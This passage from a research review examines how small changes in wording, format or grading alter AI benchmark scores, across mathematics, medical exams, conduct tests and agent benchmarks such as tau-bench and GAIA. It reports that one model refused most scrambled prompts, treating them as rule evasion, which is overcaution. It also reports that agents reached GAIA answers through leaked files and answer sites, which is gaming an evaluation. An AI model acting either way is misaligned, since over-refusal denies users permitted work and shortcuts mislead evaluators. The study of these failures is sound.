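|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B (open) | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52%, mostly refusals |
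| Nemotron-7B (open) | 53% |

The averages combine changes that had very different effects. All the models did fairly well when the text contained double negatives or redefined words. They did worse when the text was written in a grid. When the lines ran alternately left to right and right to left, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems and Qwen3-30B solved 16%. When the text ran up and down the columns instead, Gemini's score fell to 65% and Qwen's to about 1%.

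The open models' losses are weak evidence of how they would handle a typo or a reworded question. Few people write in columns, and models read and write text in chunks of several letters, called tokens, which these changes break up. The researchers also stopped each response at 32,000 tokens and counted unfinished answers as wrong. When the problems were written around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B used an average of 27,000 tokens and solved none of them, so some of its failures may have been unfinished answers.

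To test reasoning separately from unscrambling, Golikov and colleagues gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and graded only the last. All five open models did worse on a problem when it followed others. The models could therefore lose accuracy without any scrambling, although a long prompt of unrelated problems is a different kind of difficulty from an altered problem.

Claude Opus 4.6 refused most of the prompts with rearranged symbols. The researchers suspect that its safety training led it to treat scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. As with Claude's refusals in *Humanity's First Exam*, these failures are not evidence of poor reasoning.

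### Which results hold for the newest models

For school problems, the effect of new names and numbers has almost disappeared. Kutakh (*Reasoning, Code, or Both*, 2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, 1,000 pairs of original and changed problems from GSM-Symbolic. Its accuracy fell from 97.9% on the originals to 96.6% on the variants. In 18 pairs it solved the original and failed the variant, and in five it did the reverse. If the two outcomes were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. But the pairs came from just 100 problems, so a few of those problems could account for the uneven split.

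Having Haiku write and run code did not make it more consistent. With a single program per problem, it solved the original but failed the variant in 31 pairs, compared with 18 without code. Kutakh suggests that code removes few errors because the model already does school arithmetic reliably, but that a program based on a misreading of the problem will always give the wrong answer.

Frontier models can do well even under much stricter scoring. At high reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Carbon had a family score of 97.5% on the mathematical and rule-following tasks in *Humanity's First Exam*. There is also little evidence that recent models do worse when a clearly irrelevant clause is added to a problem. An ambiguous clause can still change their answers, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6.

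The evidence on competition problems is older. The models that Huang and colleagues tested had come out by early 2025, and those in VAR-MATH by the middle of that year, so their losses are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. GPT-5.4's small loss on scrambled problems is more recent, but it does not rule out memorisation. Scrambling leaves the numbers and the answer unchanged, so a model that unscrambles a famous problem and recalls its answer still gives the correct answer.

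## Reworded and reformatted questions

Outside mathematics, researchers usually test for brittleness by changing a question's wording or layout without changing its answer. Models tend to lose some accuracy, but the loss depends heavily on the kind of change. It also depends on how the evaluator reads the answers, because software sometimes marks a correct answer wrong if it is in an unexpected format.

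### Meta's tests of eight models

In the October 2026 version of Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues made 15 changes to existing benchmarks and sorted them into four groups. One group changed words, such as by adding typos or stray spaces, another added padding at both ends of the question, and a third used paraphrases by GPT-4o. The fourth added text that gave the model a persona, made an emotional appeal or explained the question at greater length.

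The evaluation covers eight benchmarks, but the main results come from the six multiple-choice ones. For each of the four groups of changes, the table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most damaging change. The next column averages those four drops, as Romanou and colleagues do. The last column averages the drops for all the changes within each group, then averages the groups.

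| Model | Original accuracy | Words | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase | Average, worst changes | Average, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
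| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 4.5 |

Taking the worst change in each group roughly doubles the average drop and hides improvements. Extra spaces at both ends of a question raised Claude's accuracy by 1.5 points, and paraphrasing raised Llama 3.1 8B's by 2 to 3 points. Romanou and colleagues seem to have picked the worst change after averaging over the benchmarks, which limits the bias from choosing the worst of many results.

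Paraphrases are probably the closest of these changes to what users do, and they lowered the scores of seven of the eight models by 1.2 points or less. About half the words could contain a typo, which is far more than most people make. When Romanou and colleagues varied the number of typos for two of the open models, accuracy fell fairly steadily as the number rose, so fewer typos should do less harm.

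GPT-5's results are odd because all 12 changes other than padding lowered its score by at least 3.5 points, including extra spaces around punctuation, which lowered Claude's by only 0.2. Losses from so many unrelated changes may have a common cause, such as a difference in how the runs were set up or marked. The size of the loss also varied widely between benchmarks. For changes to words, the 95% interval around GPT-5's 9.3-point drop runs from 4 to 17 points.

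Putting quotation marks around the questions lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 21.6 points, the largest drop in the table. When the prompt also included worked examples, quotation marks cut the model's accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%. Random guessing on questions with four or five options would score higher than 10.7%, so the model probably often failed to give an answer that the software could read. The instructions told models to put their answer between special tags, and the software read only the text between them. A missing tag is not evidence that the model knew less, though it matters to anyone whose program depends on the format.

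### One run, short reasoning and changed rankings

Romanou and colleagues ran each variant once, which matters little for average accuracy over thousands of questions but a great deal for the share of variance they attribute to wording. They put that share at about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones.

Guessing alone could produce shares of this size. Suppose a model answers 70% of the questions correctly in any wording and picks at random among four options for each wording of the rest. Its average accuracy is 77.5%, so the total variance is 0.775 × 0.225 = 0.174. The guesses contribute 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.056 within questions, or 32% of the total. The calculation would attribute that 32% to wording, although it comes from guessing on questions the model can't answer.

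The share was more than half on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models are now so similar in ability on these tests that they differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording. On questions as hard as GPQA's, guessing is at least as plausible an explanation.

They also found that a single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. The figure is high partly because any swap counts. Six models form five neighbouring pairs, and if each pair had an independent 18% chance of swapping places, the ranking would change 63% of the time. Without worked examples in the prompt, 13 of the 15 changes left a rank correlation of 0.80 or higher, where 1 means an identical order. Quotation marks and line breaks lowered it to between 0.63 and 0.67.

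Short reasoning may have exaggerated the drops. GPT-5 ran at its minimal reasoning setting and scored below Qwen3 32B on the original questions, so these were not its best results. To test whether reasoning helps, Romanou and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the three changes to words that lowered scores most, with and without instructions to reason step by step. Reasoning reduced the average drop only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

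Even the larger of those drops is smaller than the one in the main results, where the same three changes lowered Claude's score by an average of 5.1 points. The reasoning test left out questions whose answers the software couldn't extract, and it weighted every question equally instead of every benchmark. Either difference could explain the gap. Reasoning helped far more on the text tasks in *Humanity's First Exam*, although the edits there changed the task as well as its wording.

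Romanou and colleagues ran the remaining two benchmarks, which ask for free-form answers, only on Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. On HumanEval, the programming test, changes to words cut Qwen's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models often copied broken words from the question into their programs, producing lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, where the intended logic was right but the program could not run.

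On GSM8K, padding cut Qwen's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, while added text raised Llama's by 11.8 points from about 54%. Both original scores look too low for these models, since Phi-4, a smaller model, solved 93.4% of the same problems in the tests by Thakur and colleagues. The marking software may have missed many correct answers. If so, some of the changes to the questions affected the format of the answers more than the arithmetic.

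### Ten prompts, every answer position and five seeds

*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025), a test suite from Nvidia, compares changes in wording with repeated runs. It tested open models from 2024 on the MATH competition problems and two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and AGIEval. The tests used ten instruction prompts, put the correct option in each position in turn, and ran one prompt with five random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random word choices.

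Nalbandyan and colleagues report the range of accuracy alongside a "consistency rate", the share of pairs of answers to the same question that match. If eight of ten prompts produce option B and the other two produce option C, 29 of the 45 pairs match, for a rate of 64%. Qwen2 7B, the smallest model, had low accuracy but a consistency rate of 92.5% on MMLU-Pro across seeds. They value consistency and say that, of two equally accurate models, the one that repeats the same mistakes is arguably better.

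| Change | MMLU-Pro | AGIEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine or ten prompts | 1.3 to 15.2 points | 1.5 to 10.6 points | 2 to 7.9 points |
| Position of the correct option | 4 to 13.5 points | 2 to 7.5 points, with one model at 29.2 | Not applicable |

Each figure is the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy. The multiple-choice figures leave out one prompt that sharply lowered every model's score. Nalbandyan and colleagues call this drop a curious phenomenon, but the prompt began with an instruction to "reply with only a single letter", which discourages working through a problem. Only some of the other prompts included instructions to reason step by step, so part of the remaining range may also reflect how much reasoning a prompt encouraged.

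The position test is also harsher than an ordinary shuffle. It puts every correct answer at A, then every correct answer at B, and so on. A model that can answer 60% of the questions and picks A on the rest would score 100% when every correct answer was at A and 60% at every other position, a 40-point range. If the ten options were shuffled at random, it would score about 64% each time. The test is good at exposing a preference for one letter, but its range greatly overstates how much an ordinary shuffle would change a score.

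A wide range of scores also doesn't always make a comparison unreliable. Nalbandyan and colleagues note that on MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.1 70B could score 70.5% and 69.5%, or 75% and 63%, depending on the order of the answer options. The larger model leads in both cases, though the gap is 1 point in the first and 12 in the second.

Changing the seed barely affected accuracy for most models, but it changed many individual answers. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro varied by only 2.3 points across five seeds, yet it gave the same answer every time on only 37.9% of the questions. Answers were less consistent on harder questions. On the easiest MATH problems, 85% of answers were identical across seeds, compared with 29.6% on the hardest.

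### Medical examinations with altered options

Researchers have often altered medical examination questions, partly because models score so well on the originals. Some studies reorder the answer options and others replace them, and the two changes have very different effects.

*Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025) tested two changes to the same questions. Shuffling the options raised one model's average accuracy over six datasets only slightly, from 66.7% to 67.0%. Replacing the wrong options with more tempting ones made the questions harder and lowered the average to 57.1%.

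*SurgiQ* (2026) likewise shuffled the options of surgical questions for 35 models and found small changes for most of them. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) reports much more instability in medical language models, where shuffling changed 59.1% of answers on MedMCQA, a collection of medical entrance-exam questions. A model that guessed at random among four options each time would change 75% of its answers, so these models may have been guessing or choosing by position much of the time. The study also extracted the answers by pattern matching, which could have added errors.

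In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found that shuffling affected some models' scores on M-ARC, a small clinical reasoning benchmark. They then reran the same questions without changing the order, a control that most such studies lack. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

| Model | Options shuffled | Same order each time |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 11 points | 2 points |
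| GPT-5.1 | 5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 points | 2 points |

Grok 4 clearly seems sensitive to the order. For the other two, differences of 2 or 3 points on a small benchmark could easily be chance. Across the whole suite, shuffling tended to lower the scores of smaller models more than those of larger ones.

The order of answer options can matter more when a model is missing information. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu et al., 2025) tested models on 175 questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the medical image. With the images, GPT-5 scored 66.3%, and 70.9% after the options were shuffled. Without them, it scored 37.7%, well above the 20% expected from guessing, and shuffling lowered this to 32.0%. With only 175 questions, neither change is large enough to rule out chance, although shuffling also lowered other leading models' scores by 4 to 6 points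 when they had no image.

Replacing the wrong options had a much clearer effect. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy rose to 90.9% with the image and fell to 20.0% without it. The model could easily reject irrelevant options when it saw the image. Without the image, it had apparently been using clues from the original set of options, which were now gone.

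### When "none of the others" is correct

The largest losses in medical tests come from changes to what the solver has to do. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct option in questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of the 100 sampled questions.

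| Model | Original | Correct option replaced | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 points |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 points |

Bedi and colleagues argue that the clinical reasoning stays the same, so the drops suggest that models rely on familiar patterns. The drops are too large to be chance, and the two models trained to reason at length lost the least. But the task is not quite the same, because the altered version requires confidence that every other option is wrong, while someone can solve the original by choosing the best option despite having doubts about it. Doctors might also find the altered version harder, but the study did not test them.

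Another weakness of a test in which "none" is always correct is that a model could score 100% by always choosing it. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026), MediPhi, a small medical model, improved by 3.8 points on the altered Polish questions because it favoured "none". An evaluator could catch this by also adding "none" to ordinary questions, where it is wrong.

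Lasik and colleagues collected 38,431 questions and altered 68% of them. Besides the "none" substitution, they turned some questions into open-ended ones and removed the combined options from others, so that the model had to name every true statement itself. They tested 21 models, but not the flagship GPT or Claude models. The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, lost 28 points on the English exams and 31 on the Polish ones, excluding the open-ended questions.

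Much of that loss probably occurs because the reformatted questions are harder. An original question might list five statements and offer combinations such as "1, 3 and 4", so a solver who is sure of two statements can often eliminate most of the options. Without the options, the solver must judge all five statements correctly. A solver with an independent 90% chance of judging each statement correctly would get all five right 59% of the time.

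The same study has a better example of sensitivity to presentation. An earlier version of the benchmark used a prompt that included a sample answer, and models tended to favour that answer. Lasik and colleagues simplified the prompt and, where possible, restricted the output to valid answers. On the unaltered questions, Meditron3-70B's average accuracy rose from 16.8% to 55.8%, while Qwen3.5-122B's hardly changed (75.8% before, 75.1% after). Of two Polish models, PLLuM-70B trailed Bielik-11B by 15.6 points under the old method but led it by 1.3 points under the new one.

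### Correct answers marked wrong

A new prompt and output format produced a 39-point gain, but it is unclear how much of this brittleness comes from the marking. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and marked the answers in two ways.

For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the usual method checks which option the model assigns the highest probability as the next piece of text, without having it write an answer. This can go wrong if the model would normally begin with a sentence, or write "(2)" where the software looks for "B". The alternative was to let the model write its answer and have Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether it matched the correct one.

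On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the usual method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

Rules can work as well as a judge if they recognise equivalent answers. For the MATH problems, the software simplified expressions before comparing them, and both methods gave similarly stable scores. Warner and colleagues had to write more tolerant marking rules for their medical tests after finding that even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when asked for a short answer.

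Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more a product of evaluation than a flaw in the models. Their human ratings support only part of that conclusion. For each benchmark, annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. They reached the same verdict for every template on 73% of the questions.

| Benchmark | Same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|
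| SimpleQA (facts) | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 80% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 66% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 52% |

On the remaining 27% of questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others, even with human grading. Average accuracy stayed stable because gains and losses largely cancelled out. Requiring all 12 answers to be correct would cap the score at 86% on the ARC questions and 52% on GPQA. Rankings of the four open models on GPQA were still fairly unstable with the model judge, with a correlation of 0.50.

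Better marking therefore removes the huge swings in average scores but leaves many inconsistent answers. Whether to count a badly formatted answer as a failure depends on how the answer will be used. A person reading a chat can understand "(2)", but a program that accepts only "B" will reject it. An evaluator can report unreadable answers separately from wrong ones, so each reader can decide how much the format matters.

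### Does mastering a task remove the problem?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that models become consistent as they master a task. If so, a brittleness penalty adds little on easy tasks, and on hard ones it mainly reflects their difficulty.

Some of the other evidence is consistent with this. Nalbandyan and colleagues found that answers were far more stable on easy mathematics than on hard mathematics, and Hua and colleagues found the least agreement on GPQA. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also looked at an existing benchmark of questions about tables, where most questions require written answers. On one of its easier datasets, most models scored 80 to 90% and had robustness scores of about 75%. On a harder dataset about financial reports, a score of 40% and a robustness score of 50% were typical.

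They also found that no single kind of change did much more damage than the others, and suggest that changes act like interchangeable sources of noise. Brittlebench's results suggest otherwise. Qwen3 8B lost 16.5 points when its questions had quotation marks around them and at most 0.6 when GPT-4o paraphrased them. Grading problems may explain part of this difference, but an evaluator who assumed that all changes were equivalent could test only paraphrases and miss the failure.

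A model also has to master a task almost completely before its inconsistency disappears. Even on film reviews, where every model was at least 95% accurate, some answers changed with the configuration. On MMLU, two OpenAI models differed by 6 points in accuracy but by 40 points in consistency. The study used only 100 examples per dataset and no closed models, so it does not show how closely the best commercial systems follow the trend.

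When a system has mastered a task and mistakes would do little harm, checking a few varied wordings may be enough. An elaborate penalty has more inconsistency to measure when the system is good but not perfect.

### Rewording tests of conduct

Tests of conduct are meant to measure how a model tends to behave, such as whether it lies. High accuracy on a task does not show this, because a model that is able to behave well may still not do so. In a five-day project in 2026, researchers reworded prompts that test for honesty, attempts to persuade users, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. They tested 14 models on 26 variations of each prompt, from typos and layout changes to changes of tone, and used other models to judge the responses.

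Rewording changed the results in no clear pattern. A variation that made one model look worse might make another look better or have no effect on it. More capable models were not generally more consistent. In the sycophancy test, scores for nearly all the models changed more when the prompt was reworded than when the original was repeated. The evidence for this was weaker for honesty and persuasion.

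Presenting the situation as hypothetical was the only change with a consistent effect, and it made models more sycophantic. Less capable models were more affected, although a few older Llama models accounted for much of that trend. A hypothetical framing may change what a good response is, so this effect is less clearly a failure than one caused by a typo would be.

The project used only two original prompts each for honesty and persuasion and three for sycophancy, with 20 runs of each original and four of each variation. Honesty and persuasion responses were marked yes or no, so a variation's score on either one was based on eight marks per model. If the true rate were 50%, the standard error would be about 18 percentage points. The results show that testing a single phrasing can mislead, but the sample is too small to estimate how often it will.

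For a safety claim, running the same prompt more times cannot solve this problem. Suppose a model lies in response to only one wording in 20. An evaluator who picks one wording at random and runs it 1,000 times has a 95% chance of seeing no lies, while running 60 randomly chosen wordings once each gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

If none of the 60 wordings produces a lie, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the model lies on fewer than about 5% of requests like those tested. This limit applies only to the kinds of wording in the sample, so a test made up entirely of direct questions gives little evidence about hypothetical ones.

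Comparing two models on a single phrasing can also be misleading. If a model gives dishonest answers in 10% of runs on one phrasing and its predecessor did so in 15%, the newer model may be more honest, or it may just do better on that phrasing. Testing both on the same varied set of prompts would show whether the improvement holds across wordings.

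## Agents, code and robots under small changes

Most of the systems in the last two sections answered one question at a time. Agents and robots carry out tasks with many steps, and a small change to the task can affect every step.

### Why long tasks magnify small losses

If a system has an independent chance *s* of getting each of a task's *n* steps right, its chance of finishing without a mistake is *s*^*n*. Suppose a small change, such as a reworded request, lowers *s* from 99% to 98%.

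| Steps | Success at 99% per step | Success at 98% per step | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 1 point |
| 5 | 95.1% | 90.4% | 4.7 points |
| 20 | 81.8% | 66.8% | 15.0 points |
| 50 | 60.5% | 36.4% | 24.1 points |

A loss that would be hard to detect on single questions becomes a 15-point drop over 20 steps. Requiring four successes in a row on the 20-step task widens the drop to 24.9 points, from a 44.8% chance of success to 19.9%.

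Real agents do better than this if they notice their mistakes. An agent that corrects half its mistakes behaves as if *s* were 99.5% instead of 99%, which raises its success over 20 steps from 81.8% to 90.5%. Agents do worse if one mistake leads to others. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that slightly misreads a reworded research question may choose a different search strategy and build every later step on the wrong results.

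### τ-bench and its successors

In a τ-bench task, a language model plays a customer who wants, say, an earlier flight. The agent has to talk to the customer, look up and change records with software tools, and follow the company's written rules. A program then compares the final database with the correct one, so an agent that cancels the wrong booking fails even if the conversation was pleasant. The 2024 version, which introduced pass^k, covered an airline and an online shop.

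On τ-bench, the simulated customer can phrase the same request differently in each run, so a low pass^k can reflect changes in the customer's wording as well as randomness in the agent's behavior. Some later tests vary the customer deliberately. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes one, τ-Trait, that gives the customer traits such as impatience.

Researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, and Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench lists the kinds of error. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details or required the agent to cancel flights that the rules did not allow it to cancel. Other tasks referred to dates in the past, which made the request impossible.

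τ²-bench, the 2025 version of *τ-bench*, added a telephone company whose customers have to change settings on their own phones while the agent guides them. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 74% of single attempts at the shop tasks, 56% at the airline tasks and 34% at the telephone tasks. When the agent could do everything itself, GPT-4.1 gained 18 points on the telephone tasks and o4-mini gained 25. The lower scores when guiding a customer show how much a test with a passive customer can leave out, but they are not brittleness, because guiding another person is a different task.

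In March 2026, Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, released τ³-bench, which adds spoken conversations and tasks that require searching a company's internal documents. It also includes over 75 fixes to the older airline and shop tasks, according to *MAD-OPD* (2026). The document tasks are much harder. Sierra later reported about 63 points of room for improvement on the banking set, which implies a best score of about 37%. In *τ-Voice*, GPT-5 completed 85% of tasks by text, while voice agents completed 31 to 51% even with clean audio. Barres, one of the benchmark's researchers, wrote in May 2026 that voice agents had since closed most of the gap with text models that do not reason at length.

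On the older airline tasks, current agents fail fairly consistently. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) reports a single-attempt success rate of 80.7% and a pass^3 of 74.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. If every task had the same 80.7% chance of success, pass^3 would be 52.6%. Most of this agent's failures therefore fall on the same tasks each time, as System A's do. The public leaderboard gives 82.5% and 72.0% for the same agent, so differences of about two points between agents may not be meaningful.

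### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests for a paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, calculations and reading files. People typically answer over 90% of GAIA questions correctly. The protocol had four parts:

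- **Repeated runs.** Each agent attempted every task five times with identical instructions. The researchers turned off random word choice where the model allowed it.
- **Rewording.** GPT-4o wrote five casual versions of each request, with typos, abbreviations and fragments such as "latest census pls".
- **Faults.** One in five tool calls triggered a simulated fault, such as a timeout or a server error.
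- **New formats.** Tools returned the same information in a different layout. For example, `flight_number` became `flightNumber`, and 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM.

The main finding is that reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy over 24 months. In the scores published in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, average accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

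Repeated runs of the same task often ended differently. The agents tended to use the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

### What slow progress in reliability means

An agent that fails a task every time gets the same outcome consistency score as one that succeeds every time. On GAIA, the least accurate agent solved 12.9% of the questions and had an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as an agent that solved 79.2%.

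The table of airline results shows how much this matters. It uses Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku. The published scores are consistent with three runs of each task instead of the planned five, and the last two columns are derived from those scores.

| Model | Release | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks solved every time |
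|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.761 | 7 of 26 | 1 to 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 6 of 26 | 12 or 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 5 of 26 | 18 or 19 |

Outcome consistency rose by only 0.07 from the oldest model to the newest, while the number of tasks the agent could be trusted to repeat rose from at most three to at least 18. The share of unpredictable tasks is nearly the same, but the newest model consistently passes most of the tasks that the oldest consistently failed. A company deciding whether to use an agent would care more about the number of tasks it can be trusted to repeat, shown in the last column.

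An earlier version of the study made the agents look less consistent than they were. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about that version, reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. The earlier formula gave zero to any task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored no better than one that succeeded three times. Under the corrected formula, four successes out of five score 0.36. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the corrected scores range from 0.55 to 0.87.

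Inconsistent results do less harm if the agent can warn users about them. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent after every task how confident it was. Newer models are better at estimating their overall success rate, but not always at identifying which tasks they failed. One measure of how well an agent identifies its failures is the chance that it is more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 0.57 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.72.

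### Rewording and technical faults

Agents appeared to lose much less accuracy from broken tools than from casual wording. The scores below come from the equivalent Princeton page for GAIA. Each score is the share of its normal accuracy that an agent kept under a given change, capped at 1.

| Change | Lowest of 15 agents | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults in tools | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
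| New formats | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded questions | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

The fault test was milder than it sounds because, in the published pseudocode, the software around each tool retries a failed call up to three times before it reports an error. The retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, in that order. All three fail only 10.5% of the time, so the agent would see an error in about 2% of its calls. If each task took ten calls, the agent would see at least one error in about 19% of tasks. The high scores show that agents can handle occasional errors, but not that they could work with an unreliable system.

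The rewording result is harder to dismiss, but the variants themselves may cause some of the loss. GAIA requires an exact answer, so a casual rewording that blurs the requested format could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The only filters that Rabanser and colleagues describe removed stray formatting and very short texts. One of their printed examples instead makes the task easier. The original asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a rewording names France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify them.

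Leaked answers could also exaggerate the effect. Princeton researchers auditing the GAIA tests found that agents could read the correct answer in a file and sometimes went straight to websites that hosted the answers. An agent that finds an answer by searching for the question's exact words would do worse if the question were reworded, even if its reasoning had not changed. The researchers closed the leaks they found before publishing the final results.

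Rewording did less damage on τ-bench, at least to the strongest models. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer-service request leads to only a few valid actions, which limits the harm from a misreading, while an open-ended web search can go wrong in many ways. GPT-5.2 kept 87% of its accuracy on the reworded airline tasks, and GPT-5.5 kept all of it. The difference between them is weak evidence of progress, because GPT-5.2 lost only 7.7 points, or two tasks out of 26. Claude 3 Haiku also kept all of its accuracy, but its accuracy was already low.

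### Limits of the study, and an objection

There were few airline tasks, and each benchmark used a single agent design (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), which limits these results. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three designs across five models and found that the design alone could change a model's accuracy by as much as 28 points. Starace measured accuracy, but a design that checks its work or retries failed searches could easily change consistency too.

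Turning off random word choice probably made some agents look more consistent than they would be in use. This setting could not be changed for the reasoning models, so comparisons between them and the other models are uneven. The tests also changed only one condition at a time. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) proposes measuring repeated runs, rewording and faults together, because an agent can handle one well and another badly.

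Rabanser and colleagues think the objection that a capable enough agent will be reliable anyway has little practical force as long as agents still fail often and accuracy doesn't show the pattern of their failures. In the blog post, they say that accuracy on high-stakes work without supervision would have to reach 99.9 to 99.999% before that pattern stopped mattering. They expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the last. They doubt that progress will be linear, though a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years.

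The airline results give the objection some support, because the number of tasks solved every time rose along with accuracy. They also support the reply, because GPT-5.5 still had mixed results on about a fifth of the tasks, and readers could not have told from its accuracy alone whether that share was zero or half.

### Agents that depend on the wording of their own notes

The text an agent stores for itself can matter as much as the user's request. Feng and colleagues found that rewording an agent's library of skills lowered its success rate. To investigate how this dependence develops, they took copies of each agent saved at successive points in its training and gave them all the same library, in both original and edited forms.

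The edits reduced the performance of later copies of the agent more than that of earlier ones in five of the six combinations of training method and benchmark. Feng and colleagues argue that training causes this by keeping a new skill only if it helps the current agent, which fits the agent to the exact text. No edit to the content of the skills improved a finished agent's results by more than noise.

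Some of this growth was inevitable, because a success rate can fall further once training has raised it, and one agent's rose from 5.2% to 88.8%. But in the example that Feng and colleagues plot, the share of success that each copy kept also fell during training. Even with the worst edits, every finished agent did better with its library than without one, so an operator who has to edit the library would still gain from keeping it.

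### Code

Programming scores collapsed in Brittlebench, where models copied broken words into their programs. That result is a poor predictor of how coding agents perform, because they can run a program, see the error and fix it.

Changing the output format had almost no net effect on Claude Opus 4.7, a strong recent model. GitKraken's *Anthropic / claude-opus-4.7* gives the model's results on 204 tasks involving git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. The model answered each task once in plain text and once in JSON, a structured format that programs can read.

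| | Correct in JSON | Wrong in JSON |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct in plain text** | 189 | 6 |
| **Wrong in plain text** | 5 | 4 |

Its accuracy was 95.6% in plain text and 95.1% in JSON, but 11 tasks were right in one format and wrong in the other, so it got both right on only 92.6% of tasks. Some of these differences are probably chance, since each version ran once.

These tasks changed how the model had to answer but kept the user's wording the same. Rewording a bug report fairly is harder than rewording an arithmetic problem. A published report may include an error message and the name of the faulty file, while a hurried colleague might write only that the login page crashes. If an agent fixes the bug from the first description but not the second, it may have lacked information that any programmer would need. A fair variant must keep every detail the fix depends on, including behaviour that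 the hidden tests check.

### Robots

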